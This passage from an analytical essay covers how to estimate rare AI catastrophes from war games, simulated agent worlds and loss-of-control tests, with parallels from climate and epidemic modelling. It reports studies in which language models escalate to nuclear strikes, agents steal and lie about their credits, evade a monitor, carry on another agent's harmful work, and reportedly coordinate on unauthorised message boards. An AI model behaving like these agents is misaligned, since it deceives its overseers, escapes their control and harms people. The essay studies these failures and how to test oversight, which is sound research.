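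Comparing rare outcomes between conditions is even harder. Suppose a policy halves the risk of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, as the toy company's better reviewer does. An experiment needs about 4,700 groups in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting this, or 47,000 players at five to a group. If a policy raises the share of groups that go on alert from 30% to 65%, 28 groups per condition are enough. Experimental war games with people can therefore test what causes common responses to a crisis, but they provide almost no evidence about rare ones.

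For *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, recruited people with at least ten years of national security experience. It randomly varied what they knew about a rival power's use of AI and found no observable effect on their strategy. Such people are scarce, whereas almost anyone can play SIGNAL online. Andrew Reddie, one of SIGNAL's designers, listed the difference between elite and ordinary players among the open questions in slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament. Organisers can have large samples if the two groups behave alike, but otherwise even thousands of games with students may only show how students behave.

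### Language models as players

Language models are always available to play, and researchers can rerun the same game as often as their budget allows. The best-known early example of such a game is in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Copies of the same model controlled eight fictional nations, which chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, on each of 14 simulated days. Fixed rules changed each nation's resources, while a separate language model described the consequences.

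The researchers ran three scenarios ten times with each of five models. All five escalated at first, and none showed a significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 chose a nuclear strike in 0.21% of its actions. Each run contained hundreds of actions, so this came to an average of 1.2 strikes per run. Estimating the probability of nuclear war requires the share of runs with at least one strike. Neither figure gives that share, because several strikes can fall in the same run.

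GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched no nuclear strikes in 30 runs each. Even if we pool the three scenarios, each model's true rate could still be nearly 10% per run, by the rule of three. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear strikes in about 7% of its actions. Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and its models are now several generations old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar escalation in 12 newer models.

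These results don't show whether people would have acted the same way. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. They first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. After the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, they advised on what to do next. For each version of the test, a language model simulated 80 games, writing a whole team's discussion and then choosing the team's actions.

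The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, however, the comparison would more often than not miss a true gap of 15 percentage points on an action that half the teams choose. The models may therefore agree with the experts less than these counts suggest.

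The discussions differed more obviously. Human experts argued, while the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the model that all the players were strict pacifists, or that all were aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the team's choices. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices. The researchers expected better models to produce better discussions. But the lack of variety is a serious fault in studying rare disasters, because a disaster may depend on one reckless leader or one stubborn dissenter.

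### Nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or an unauthorised act.

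Over 21 games and 329 turns, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Each model occupied 14 seats, counting both sides when it played itself:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six seats in games without a deadline and in all eight of its seats in games with one. Payne cautions that deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference.

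The 95% figure pools different scenarios and different pairs of models, and Payne did not rerun one match many times from the same start, so it is not an in-simulator probability. The last column is even less informative because it represents three cases, and in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme before the accident rule raised it to all-out war. If the game had made accidents rarer, there would probably have been fewer such wars, even with the same models.

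No people played this game, so it can't show how far the models' behaviour differed from what humans would have done in the same roles. Governments have gone more than 80 years without using a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers, which suggests a large difference. But real crises don't have the game's victory conditions, and Payne says the historical record may partly reflect luck. Payne argues that simulations like this one can become a powerful tool only if researchers first calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

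Payne's game does provide a narrower kind of ground truth, because every forecast of an opponent's move could be checked within the same turn. On an escalation ladder where all-out war is 1,000, Claude's forecasts in games without a deadline missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages don't show the errors that mattered most. In one game with a deadline, Claude had almost won by the second-last turn. It had noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's restraint, but still forecast a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

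Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, left out interaction so that they could collect many more answers. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and posed each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers chose a threat. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

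All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Even a model that gave the same answer to a prompt 85% of the time would give five matching answers on only 44% of prompts. Asking once can therefore miss the answer a model usually gives, and estimating how often it gives each answer takes many more than five tries. Jensen and colleagues stress that the scenarios have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures what models tend to recommend and can't show which model has better judgment.

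Some researchers are trying to connect such games to real behaviour. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland and compares the models' actions with those of governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to check whether theories of conflict produce coherent behaviour in an artificial setting, but says that such experiments cannot replace historical analysis or experiments with people.

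### What the objections rule out

Critics object that players know the stakes aren't real. In RAND's first political war games, in the 1950s, mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their version, while social scientists showed restraint in theirs, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021). Emery attributes the difference to the greater realism of the social scientists' game, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. The two groups also differed in training and outlook, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of realism. But it does show that two games about the same conflict, at the same institution, can give opposite impressions of how readily people use nuclear weapons.

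Because of this objection, a game can't be used to estimate how often people would behave in a certain way in a real crisis. The objection matters less for a randomised comparison, since the stakes are equally unreal in every condition. If a warning system makes players half as likely to go on alert, it may well make real leaders less likely to do so too, unless fear changes how they respond to warnings. The same problem applies to language models. Rivera and colleagues told theirs that their actions had real-world consequences, but a model may detect that it is being tested.

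The other main complaint is that umpires build their own beliefs into the result. If the umpire of an AI game thinks inspections catch cheating, they will catch it in that game, and a policy of inspections will look successful. Umpired games therefore can't be used to compare oversight policies or count disasters. Fixed rules are better because critics can see the assumptions, change them and play again, but the rules can be just as wrong as an umpire's opinion. Some simulations use a language model as the umpire, which replaces the human umpire's beliefs with the model's assumptions.

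Defenders answer that the games were never meant to give probabilities. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, recommend them for studying rare events and subjects where evidence is hard to observe. *Rehearsing the Future*, a forum post in favour of AI exercises, says they uncover blind spots and give people practice at deciding under pressure. Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, sees them as a source of structured feedback in a field that is still largely speculative. Neither objection refutes this. If a single session reveals that two agencies each expect the other to shut down a dangerous AI system, the organisers can check what the law says, even if the crisis was invented or the umpire was biased.

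Anyone who makes this defence can't also cite the games as evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Axios reported that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" that competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The game can show how competition might do that, and it may give players good reasons to worry more, but it can't show how likely that outcome is.

A test of forecasters can avoid both objections by asking only what the players did in the game, which is a fact whatever their motives. Organisers could describe the cyber game to forecasters who haven't seen the results and ask what share of groups went on nuclear alert. The answer, 36% with a standard error of about five percentage points, is precise enough to show that a forecast of 5% or 80% is wrong. The test could not separate forecaster A from forecaster B on the chance of nuclear use, because no cases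 in 101 groups is consistent with both 1% and 0.1%.

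## Comparing oversight policies in simulated worlds of AI agents

Simulated worlds of AI agents allow a fairer comparison of oversight policies than umpired crisis games, because the agents act, a program records what they did, and researchers can run the same situation with and without a policy. Few published studies do all of this, and the best-known one reports figures from a single run of each condition.

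### A paired test of a policy

Before running a test, researchers should write down how they define the harm and the useful work that the policy might prevent. If they choose the definitions after seeing the results, they can often find ones under which their favoured policy wins. They should also fix the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps checking and stops at the first favourable result will find effects that aren't there.

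The researchers then save a range of starting states, since a policy may help a company under little pressure but fail in one that is racing a rival. They run each state with and without the policy, using the same random seeds, so that paired runs face the same chance events until the policy changes something. After many such pairs, they report the difference in harm alongside the difference in useful work.

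The toy company shows how many runs this takes. Its better reviewer cuts the annual risk of catastrophe from about 1% to 0.5%. If the two arms use separate random numbers, each needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The answer is about 4,700 runs per arm, the same as for groups of human players, or 9,400 in total.

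Shared seeds reduce the number of runs needed. If the better reviewer again catches everything the other one catches, both runs in most pairs end the same way. In about one pair in 200, the weaker reviewer lets a catastrophe through and the better one prevents it, and the reverse never happens. If the reviewers were equally good, each pair with different outcomes would be equally likely to favor either one, so the probability that six such pairs all favor the same reviewer would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. A researcher has an 80% chance of seeing at least six after running about 1,600 pairs, which is 3,200 runs instead of 9,400.

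Forking only when an agent does something harmful saves even more computation, because the two histories are identical until then. Harmful actions occur in fewer than one year in ten, so the researcher can run 1,600 years with the weaker reviewer and fork only the 150 or so in which one occurs.

But shared seeds greatly reduce the number of pairs needed only if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, perhaps because they are different AI models, the better reviewer will sometimes miss an action that the weaker one would have caught. The test then needs about 4,400 pairs, almost as many as with separate random numbers. Shared seeds also help less with language-model agents, as Shah noted. Researchers can still start both arms from the same situation, which removes the variation between situations, but chance will still affect what happens within each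 one.

The number of useful actions a policy blocks is much easier to measure than the number of catastrophes it prevents. Suppose the old reviewer also blocks 1% of harmless actions and the new one blocks 3%. The company loses 20 more useful actions a year and avoids one catastrophe about every 200 years, so it loses roughly 4,000 useful actions for each catastrophe prevented. Ten runs per arm are enough to estimate the 20 lost actions with a standard error of about two. Those same runs would most likely contain no catastrophe in either arm, so a small trial will usually make a good oversight policy look as if it only blocks useful actions.

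### Five towns in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town built by the company Emergence AI. Its ten AI agents have roles such as scientist or conflict mediator, and can visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools. They must earn energy to survive, and can change the town's rules if 70% of those voting agree. In May 2026 the researchers reported on five such towns, which ran for up to 15 days. All had the same roles, starting conditions and rules against theft, violence, arson and deception, and differed only in the AI models behind the agents.

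The crime counts below come from the company's own account, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, and the other columns from the paper:

| Model behind the agents | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, all dead within four days | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, all dead within seven days | 0 |
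| A mix of all four | 352 | 3 | 12 |

(The deception figure for Claude leaves out 11 statements that belonged to experiments the agents had announced. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, not 352.)

The towns rank differently depending on the measure. GPT-5-mini's town had almost no crime, but its agents died because they didn't do what was needed to survive. Everyone in Gemini's town survived, but it had the most crime. Claude's town had no crime but the most confirmed lies, nearly all from agents who told their neighbours they had run out of credits when the ledger showed they hadn't. Akkil and colleagues report eleven indicators and argue that no single one is sufficient. Using several indicators is reasonable for describing a society, but anyone testing a policy this way would have to name the main measure beforehand.

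The deception counts also depend on how carefully someone checks them. A language model first flagged 29 suspicious statements in Claude's town and 28 in the mixed one, which made the two look about equally dishonest. The researchers then compared each flagged statement with the credit ledger and the logs, and confirmed only 12 of the mixed town's 28 as deceptive. Some of the others were true reports of theft or arson that the model had wrongly flagged.

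Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times. They write that the general course of each town was consistent across runs while the numbers varied, and they publish figures from one "representative" run per town. The repeated runs got lost as the results spread, and Fortune (2026) reported five 15-day simulations. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the collapse of Grok's town, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary credits Gemini with maintaining order, although Gemini's town had the most crime of the five.

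A single run can show that an outcome is possible, for example that ten agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast can die out within four days under these rules. But it gives almost no information about how often that happens. One collapse in one run only shows, with 95% confidence, that the probability of collapse is above 5%. Five collapses in five runs would raise that bound to 55%. The ten agents in a town don't count as ten independent observations, because they fight, trade and vote with one another.

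Still, these towns differ so much that a few runs of each might settle the main comparison. If Grok's town died out in all four of its runs and Claude's survived in all four, a split that complete would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. The researchers may already have enough runs to show this, in which case they would only need to publish the outcome of each one.

The findings about the mixed town need more evidence. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues interpret this difference as the influence of better-behaved neighbours, but the comparison rests on three Grok agents in one run. Emergence AI also writes that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics" in the mixed town. The paper records three crimes by Claude agents there, all by the same agent. Both publications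 state that they make no causal claims about the models. Testing whether neighbours influence an agent's behaviour would require forking the mixed town, changing the neighbours in one copy and running both copies many times.

The researchers varied only the model across the five towns, so they didn't test an oversight policy. They could use the platform to test one, for instance by adding an inspector to one of two copies of a saved town. The agents receive live news and weather, so the researchers would have to switch those off, which the platform allows, or feed both copies the same recording.

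The Chinese financial news item *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, from 华尔街见闻, describes a follow-up experiment in which Emergence ran seven identical worlds for 16 days, each with a different AI, and suddenly exposed the agents to phishing and false information. In one scenario, agents accepted a false report without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The researchers would need to run copies of the same world without the false report to find out how much it contributed to the vote.

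### Predicting loss of control from cheaper tests

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran many more cases in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They gave 13 models short tests for motives that conflict with human intentions, the ability to do harm, and the ability to avoid detection. They multiplied the three results into one score because they reasoned that control is lost only when all three are present. A model with three results of 0.5 scores 0.125, and a model with any result of zero scores zero.

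To test whether the score predicts failures, they ran every model through 400 longer cases in a contained environment. The cases covered 20 scenarios, each in 20 versions that differed only in surface details. A case counted as a failure if the agent completed the scenario's harmful goal and a second AI model, GPT-4.1, did not notice when it reviewed the record. They used each model's failure rate as the ground truth for judging the score.

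Across the 13 models, the score's correlation with the average failure rate was 0.84. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. When Huang and colleagues matched scores to failure rates for each model in each scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation. This lower figure matters more for deciding where to use a model, because that decision depends on knowing which situations are dangerous for it. Part of the drop is noise, since a failure rate of 30% measured on 20 cases has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

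The score and the outcome are also not independent, because the researchers built each scenario around three of the traits that the score measures. In some scenarios the written instructions push the agent towards the harmful goal, so the failure rate partly reflects how readily a model obeys bad instructions rather than how often it would pursue such goals unprompted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations stand in for real losses of control, which nobody can safely observe, and that more realistic simulations are needed.

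The same 400 cases then served as a policy test. The researchers retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, in three ways and measured both the failures and the effect on five general benchmarks:

| Training | Failure rate | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 86.2 |
| Against the model's worst motive only | 28% | 85.2 |
| Against every motive that scored above a threshold | 25% | 85.7 |
| Against all five motives | 25% | 83.5 |

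Few studies compare both harm and loss of ability like this. Training only against the motives that scored badly looks like the best choice because it gave the full reduction in failures with almost no loss of ability. The difference in lost ability is less certain than it appears, because almost half of the 2.7-point drop from the broadest training could come from one extra wrong answer on each of two mathematics contests with about 30 questions.

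Huang and colleagues also tried a monitor that they had told about the model's particular weaknesses. The failure rate fell from 32% to 30%, about 8 cases in 400. Failures fell by 11 and 5 cases in two of the four risk areas, so they must have risen by about 8 in the other two. If no other cases changed, that is 16 improvements against 8 setbacks. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak. Combining this monitor with the selective training brought the rate down to 22%.

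The researchers could compare the two monitors much more precisely with the same number of cases. A monitor reads the record only after the agent has finished, so both could judge the same recorded runs, which would remove chance differences in the agent's behavior from the comparison. The researchers could also show both monitors records of harmless work, because a monitor told to expect deception may see it where there is none, and benchmark scores don't measure false alarms.

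### Harm that spreads between agents

Some oversight policies can only be tested on groups of agents. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) start from reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through unauthorised message boards. They propose that such failures spread like an epidemic. One agent makes a rare unsafe choice, and other agents receive its work and continue it. The failure grows if it spreads faster than agents correct themselves or people contain it.

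In the simplest version of their model, an affected agent passes its work to d others before it recovers or somebody stops it, and each of them continues the harmful course with probability q. The reproduction number is R = d × q. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads on average to a total of

1 / (1 − R)

affected agents. With q at 0.4 and d at 2, R is 0.8 and the average is five. A policy that halves the number of handoffs brings R down to 0.4 and the average to about 1.7, a reduction of two-thirds. With three handoffs R would be 1.2, and the outbreak could grow until the model's assumptions break down. A test of one agent at a time would miss this effect entirely.

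The experiment measures one link in such a chain. Wu and colleagues wrote 20 workplace scenarios and ran each model through them under three conditions: an ordinary task, a direct request to do something harmful, and another agent's unfinished work in which a harmful step was already under way. The ground truth was a log, outside the agent's control, of the forbidden actions the agent carried out. Refusals, failed attempts and alarming remarks did not count as harm.

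| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Inherited work | Scenarios in which only inherited work / only a direct request led to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 2 / 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 9 / 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 7 / 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 7 / 0 |

The coin-flip reasoning from the toy company applies to the paired comparison in the last column. For DeepSeek, nine scenarios changed, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance 0.4% of the time. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the split was seven to one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 7% of the time. Qwen obeyed nearly every direct request, so inherited work could not make things much worse. Pairing let Wu and colleagues find a large effect with only 20 scenarios, but they ran each scenario once per condition, so small effects could easily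 be luck.

Twenty runs provide very little evidence about how outbreaks start. Wu and colleagues point out that finding no harm in 20 ordinary tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%, and a company with thousands of agents would care about rates far below that. They also state that they did not observe an outbreak. The study does not estimate how often agents pass work on, whether a second agent would infect a third, or how fast agents recover.

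A policy test should count useful work as well as harm, as one of their side experiments shows. When DeepSeek received only part of the earlier agent's work, it did no harm in any of 60 runs, but it didn't complete any tasks safely either. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved. Judged by harm alone, shortening the shared history would look like a perfect policy, just as GPT-5-mini's town looks peaceful if we ignore the deaths.

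Wu and colleagues recommend training agents to question work they inherit and cutting unnecessary connections between agents, but they have not tested either measure. They suggest a sensible trial that would compare matched runs with training alone, fewer connections alone, both, and neither, and would count false alarms and lost collaboration as well as the harm prevented.

### Monitoring a group that keeps learning

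Helm and colleagues compared two versions of a control chart, a monitoring rule from factory quality control that raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range. In their simulation, five agents ask one another questions from a list of 50, and the correct answers to ten of the questions change over time. In some runs, one agent begins giving useless answers at step 400. The researchers programmed that change, so they know which alarms are right.

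A chart whose normal range came from steps 100 to 300 raised repeated false alarms in a group with no saboteur because the agents kept learning. A chart that recalculated the range from the latest 200 steps raised few alarms. Both charts used the same simulated history, so random variation in the agents' behavior can't explain the difference. In 100 runs of each situation, however, the recalculating chart raised fewer alarms when a saboteur changed gradually than when it changed quickly.

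Helm and colleagues also simulated agents that never replaced an old answer, a rule a manager might impose to avoid the problem. The group quickly settled into a fixed pattern, which is easy to monitor, but its accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than guessing.

A hundred runs are plenty to compare alarm rates of this size, since a rate of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, but they would not be enough for the toy company's reviewers. The simple stand-in for the language model also let Helm and colleagues repeat the analysis with up to 100,000 agents.

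### Calculating the effect of a real delay

Policies for the whole AI industry are too large to test in a sandbox, so researchers calculate their effects instead. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A day later, the AI Futures Project published a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and added that this was probably slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

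Six weeks shrink to a few days because the company's other research continues in the meantime. In the same model, a rule that applies to every new system has a larger effect. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and the estimates for the longer wait "generously" assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

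This policy comparison works like a paired test, with one history that includes the delay and one that doesn't. We can detect a difference of three days in a computer model because everything else in the two histories is identical. In reality, nobody will observe the second history. Even if we could rerun the world, detecting a three-day shift would take about 230,000 histories in each arm if the arrival date varied between histories with a standard deviation of only one year. So no outcome can show that the estimate was right, or that the true figure was three weeks.

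Some inputs to such calculations can be checked. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much a slowdown in computing power would delay AI progress. The estimate relies on a theoretical link between the computing power used to train a model and the length of task it can complete. The researchers tested this link on two families of open models and found a roughly linear relationship between the logarithms of the two quantities. This supports one part of the calculation, although the relationship may not hold for future models.

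The ranking of Lifland's policies may also be more reliable than the estimated days of delay, since all three estimates come from the same model and share many of its errors. Even if the estimates are accurate, a delay of two or three days, or of two months, reduces the risk of catastrophe only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. The size of that reduction would need its own estimate.

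## How climate and epidemic modellers use simulated data as truth

Climate scientists have faced the same problem for decades. They can't check a projection of European summers in the 2050s until the 2050s, and the worst floods and heat waves are too rare for a century of weather records to show how often they happen. Epidemic modellers get their answers sooner, but each outbreak happens only once, the data are patchy, and people change their behaviour as the disease spreads. Both fields have therefore treated simulated data as the truth, and both can compare at least some of the results with what later happened.

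### One model as reality

In a perfect-model test, researchers treat one model's output as if it were the real world. They give a method part of that output and test whether it can recover the rest. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025) describes a simple case based on a 1,000-year simulation of the climate before industrialisation. The researchers train a generative AI model on 36 consecutive years, about the length of a modern weather record. They then check whether it can produce heat extremes that are absent from those 36 years but consistent with 660 other years withheld from training. They repeat the test with six different training segments, because any single segment might be unusually informative.

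Such tests detect overfitting, where a method matches the known period closely but fails on the hidden one. If the hidden period were the real future, nobody would notice the failure. The result may also depend on which model is treated as the truth, so climate scientists usually repeat the test with each available model in that role, as the explanatory page *model as truth* describes.

The test is too easy if the method and the "reality" share the same assumptions. *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework* (O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) made it harder by using a newer generation of climate models as the reality and an older generation for the projections. Five research groups had methods for improving climate projections by comparing models with past observations. Instead of real observations, each group received 125 anonymous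 records from the newer models, covering 1860 to 2014. The groups used these records to adjust the older models' projections, and the organisers compared the results with the simulated climate of 2041 to 2060, which they had withheld. The newer models represent some processes better, such as how clouds interact with airborne particles, and 87 of the 125 records came from models that warm more in response to carbon dioxide than any in the older generation.

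Most of the methods improved projections of summer temperature and helped somewhat with winter temperature. They did not improve rainfall projections, and often made the winter ones worse. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that warming stands out from natural variation in the historical period, while natural variation still largely hides any change in European rainfall. Testing a method only on temperature would not have revealed the problem with rainfall.

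The summer temperature projections were also overconfident, with ranges too narrow for their errors, mainly when the record came from one of the more sensitive models. O'Reilly and colleagues note that a simpler test, with all the records drawn from the older generation, could hardly have revealed this. Combining the five methods with equal weight gave the best average rank for temperature across the three European regions. It also brought the share of outcomes beyond the projections' 1st and 99th percentiles close to the expected level. But several of the newer models are direct descendants of the older ones, so an error shared by both generations would go unnoticed.

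### Unprecedented rain in the UK

In January 2014, south-east England had 30% more rain than in any previous January for over a century. The weather record is too short to show whether this was a freak event or the region had been lucky until then, but weather centres keep large archives of old forecasts, each of which describes a plausible month that didn't happen.

Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017), in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, called their way of using these archives UNSEEN, for "UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles". They used forecasts from the UK Met Office's model for every year from 1980 to 2015. For each start date, the model had been run 40 times from slightly different initial conditions, and the runs soon diverged because the atmosphere is chaotic. Together the runs provided 22,400 simulated winter months, over a hundred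 times as many as in the observed record for the same period.

Before counting extremes, the researchers checked how realistic the model was. They drew thousands of series from the simulations, each as long as the real record, and calculated each one's mean, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). The model passed if the observed value of each statistic fell within the middle 95% of the simulated values, as all four did for south-east England.

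The count gave a 7% chance that at least one month in a given winter would break its rainfall record. Across four regions of England where the model passed, the chance of a record somewhere was 34% each winter. Using a sparser observational record going back to 1880 lowered the 7% to 6%. The large sample also ruled out some possibilities that the short record could not. Based on 35-year samples, the chance of a month with at least 234 mm of rain could have been as high as 1% per winter. In the full set of simulations it was about 0.05%, although that figure is based on just two simulated months.

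The regional result can be tested within a few years. If the 34% is right and winters are independent, the chance of ten winters without a record in any of the four regions is less than 2%. For the 7% figure, the chance of ten winters without a record is 48%, so such a run would be very weak evidence against it.

Passing the fidelity check is weaker evidence about the tails than it may seem. Suppose that yearly rainfall follows a normal distribution and that a model gets the mean right but makes the standard deviation 10% too large. With only 30 years of observations, the model would still pass a check of its standard deviation about nine times in ten. Its errors would grow as the event became rarer:

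| Threshold above the mean, in true standard deviations | True chance | Model's chance | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.014% | 4.4 times |

### An Amazon flood that came from a correction

A simulated extreme may also have an impossible cause. Kelder, Wanders and colleagues examined 2,000 simulated years of Amazon floods in *Interpreting extreme climate impacts from large ensemble simulations* (2022). The simulations were produced by feeding rainfall from a climate model into a river model. The two largest floods were far beyond anything in the 30-year record of river flow. They might have been real possibilities that the record was too short to show, or errors.

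The researchers couldn't use statistics to determine whether the extreme simulated floods were realistic. They tried two standard ways of correcting the simulated floods to match observations. One rescaled all the floods by the same factor and kept the extremes. The other matched the whole distribution to the record, which gave an excellent fit but removed the extremes. If those extremes were realistic, the better-fitting correction had removed the information the researchers wanted.

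They then traced how the largest flood developed. Real Amazon floods build up over months as rain moves across the basin, but this one peaked in July, after a sudden surge from two southern tributaries that contribute little to observed floods. The original climate simulation had no heavy rain there. The simulation was too dry in that season, so an earlier correction had multiplied its rainfall, in places by more than 100, to match the observed average. This turned a few ordinary showers into enough rain to cause the flood.

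Kelder and colleagues recommend three checks on simulated extremes: whether the model can represent the relevant processes, whether its statistics match the record, and whether the chain of events behind an extreme is physically credible. Anyone who finds an AI catastrophe in a simulated world could carry out the last check by reading through the run, but they would have less to compare it with than hydrologists, who had seen several real Amazon floods and knew how they develop.

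### Heat waves that happen once in a million years

Some heat waves are too rare to study even with an archive of forecasts. Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2017), in *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models*, used a method related to splitting. They ran hundreds of simulations of the atmosphere side by side and paused them at regular intervals. At each pause, they copied the simulations heading towards a hot European season, adding small disturbances, and dropped cooler ones. They then weighted each remaining simulation to correct for this selection.

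They studied seasons in which western Europe averages at least 2°C above normal for 90 days. An ordinary simulation of 1,000 years contained one such season, while a single experiment with the algorithm produced several hundred using a fraction of the computing. With six experiments, which together took as much computing as about 1,100 simulated years, they could estimate the frequency of heat waves that happen once every 1 million to 10 million years. For events that happen every 10 to 300 years, the algorithm's estimates agreed with those from the ordinary simulation, which is good evidence that the weights were right.

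The agreement shows that the algorithm recovers the model's own probabilities. Ragone and colleagues used a simpler climate model than the best available, and no weather record could confirm that an event happens once in a million years. *Rare event algorithm study of extreme warm summers and heat waves* (2020) applied the method to a more realistic model that includes daily and seasonal cycles, again alongside an ordinary 1,000-year simulation.

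### Very large ensembles from machine learning

Machine-learned emulators have since greatly reduced the computing needed for ordinary counting. An emulator is an AI model that learns from past weather, or from a physics-based model's output, how the atmosphere changes from one step to the next. Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, used one to generate 10,560 years of weather for the United States. Engineers who design dams and nuclear plants need to know the rainfall in the worst storm in 10,000 years, and they usually estimate it by fitting a curve to about a century of data. With thousands of simulated years, Paciorek and Cooley could test the curves against a direct count.

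The most common approach, fitting a curve to the wettest day of each year, greatly overestimated the extremes, especially in the wettest places. This happened because many years contain no extreme storm, and those years distort the curve. Fitting only the 499 wettest days in the whole simulation gave estimates close to the count. The count is noisy, with a relative error of about 30%, because a place should have only about ten 1-in-1,000-year storms in 10,560 years. But the same pattern appeared across the country, so noise at individual places can't explain it.

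Because this result concerns a statistical method, it may well hold even if the emulator's storms are somewhat wrong. The amounts of rain depend much more on the emulator. In 56% of places, for example, the simulated rainfall seemed to have an upper limit, whereas earlier studies generally found none. Including too many moderate storms may have skewed the earlier results, or the emulator may be unable to produce the most violent storms. Simulating more years with the same emulator would not show which explanation is right.

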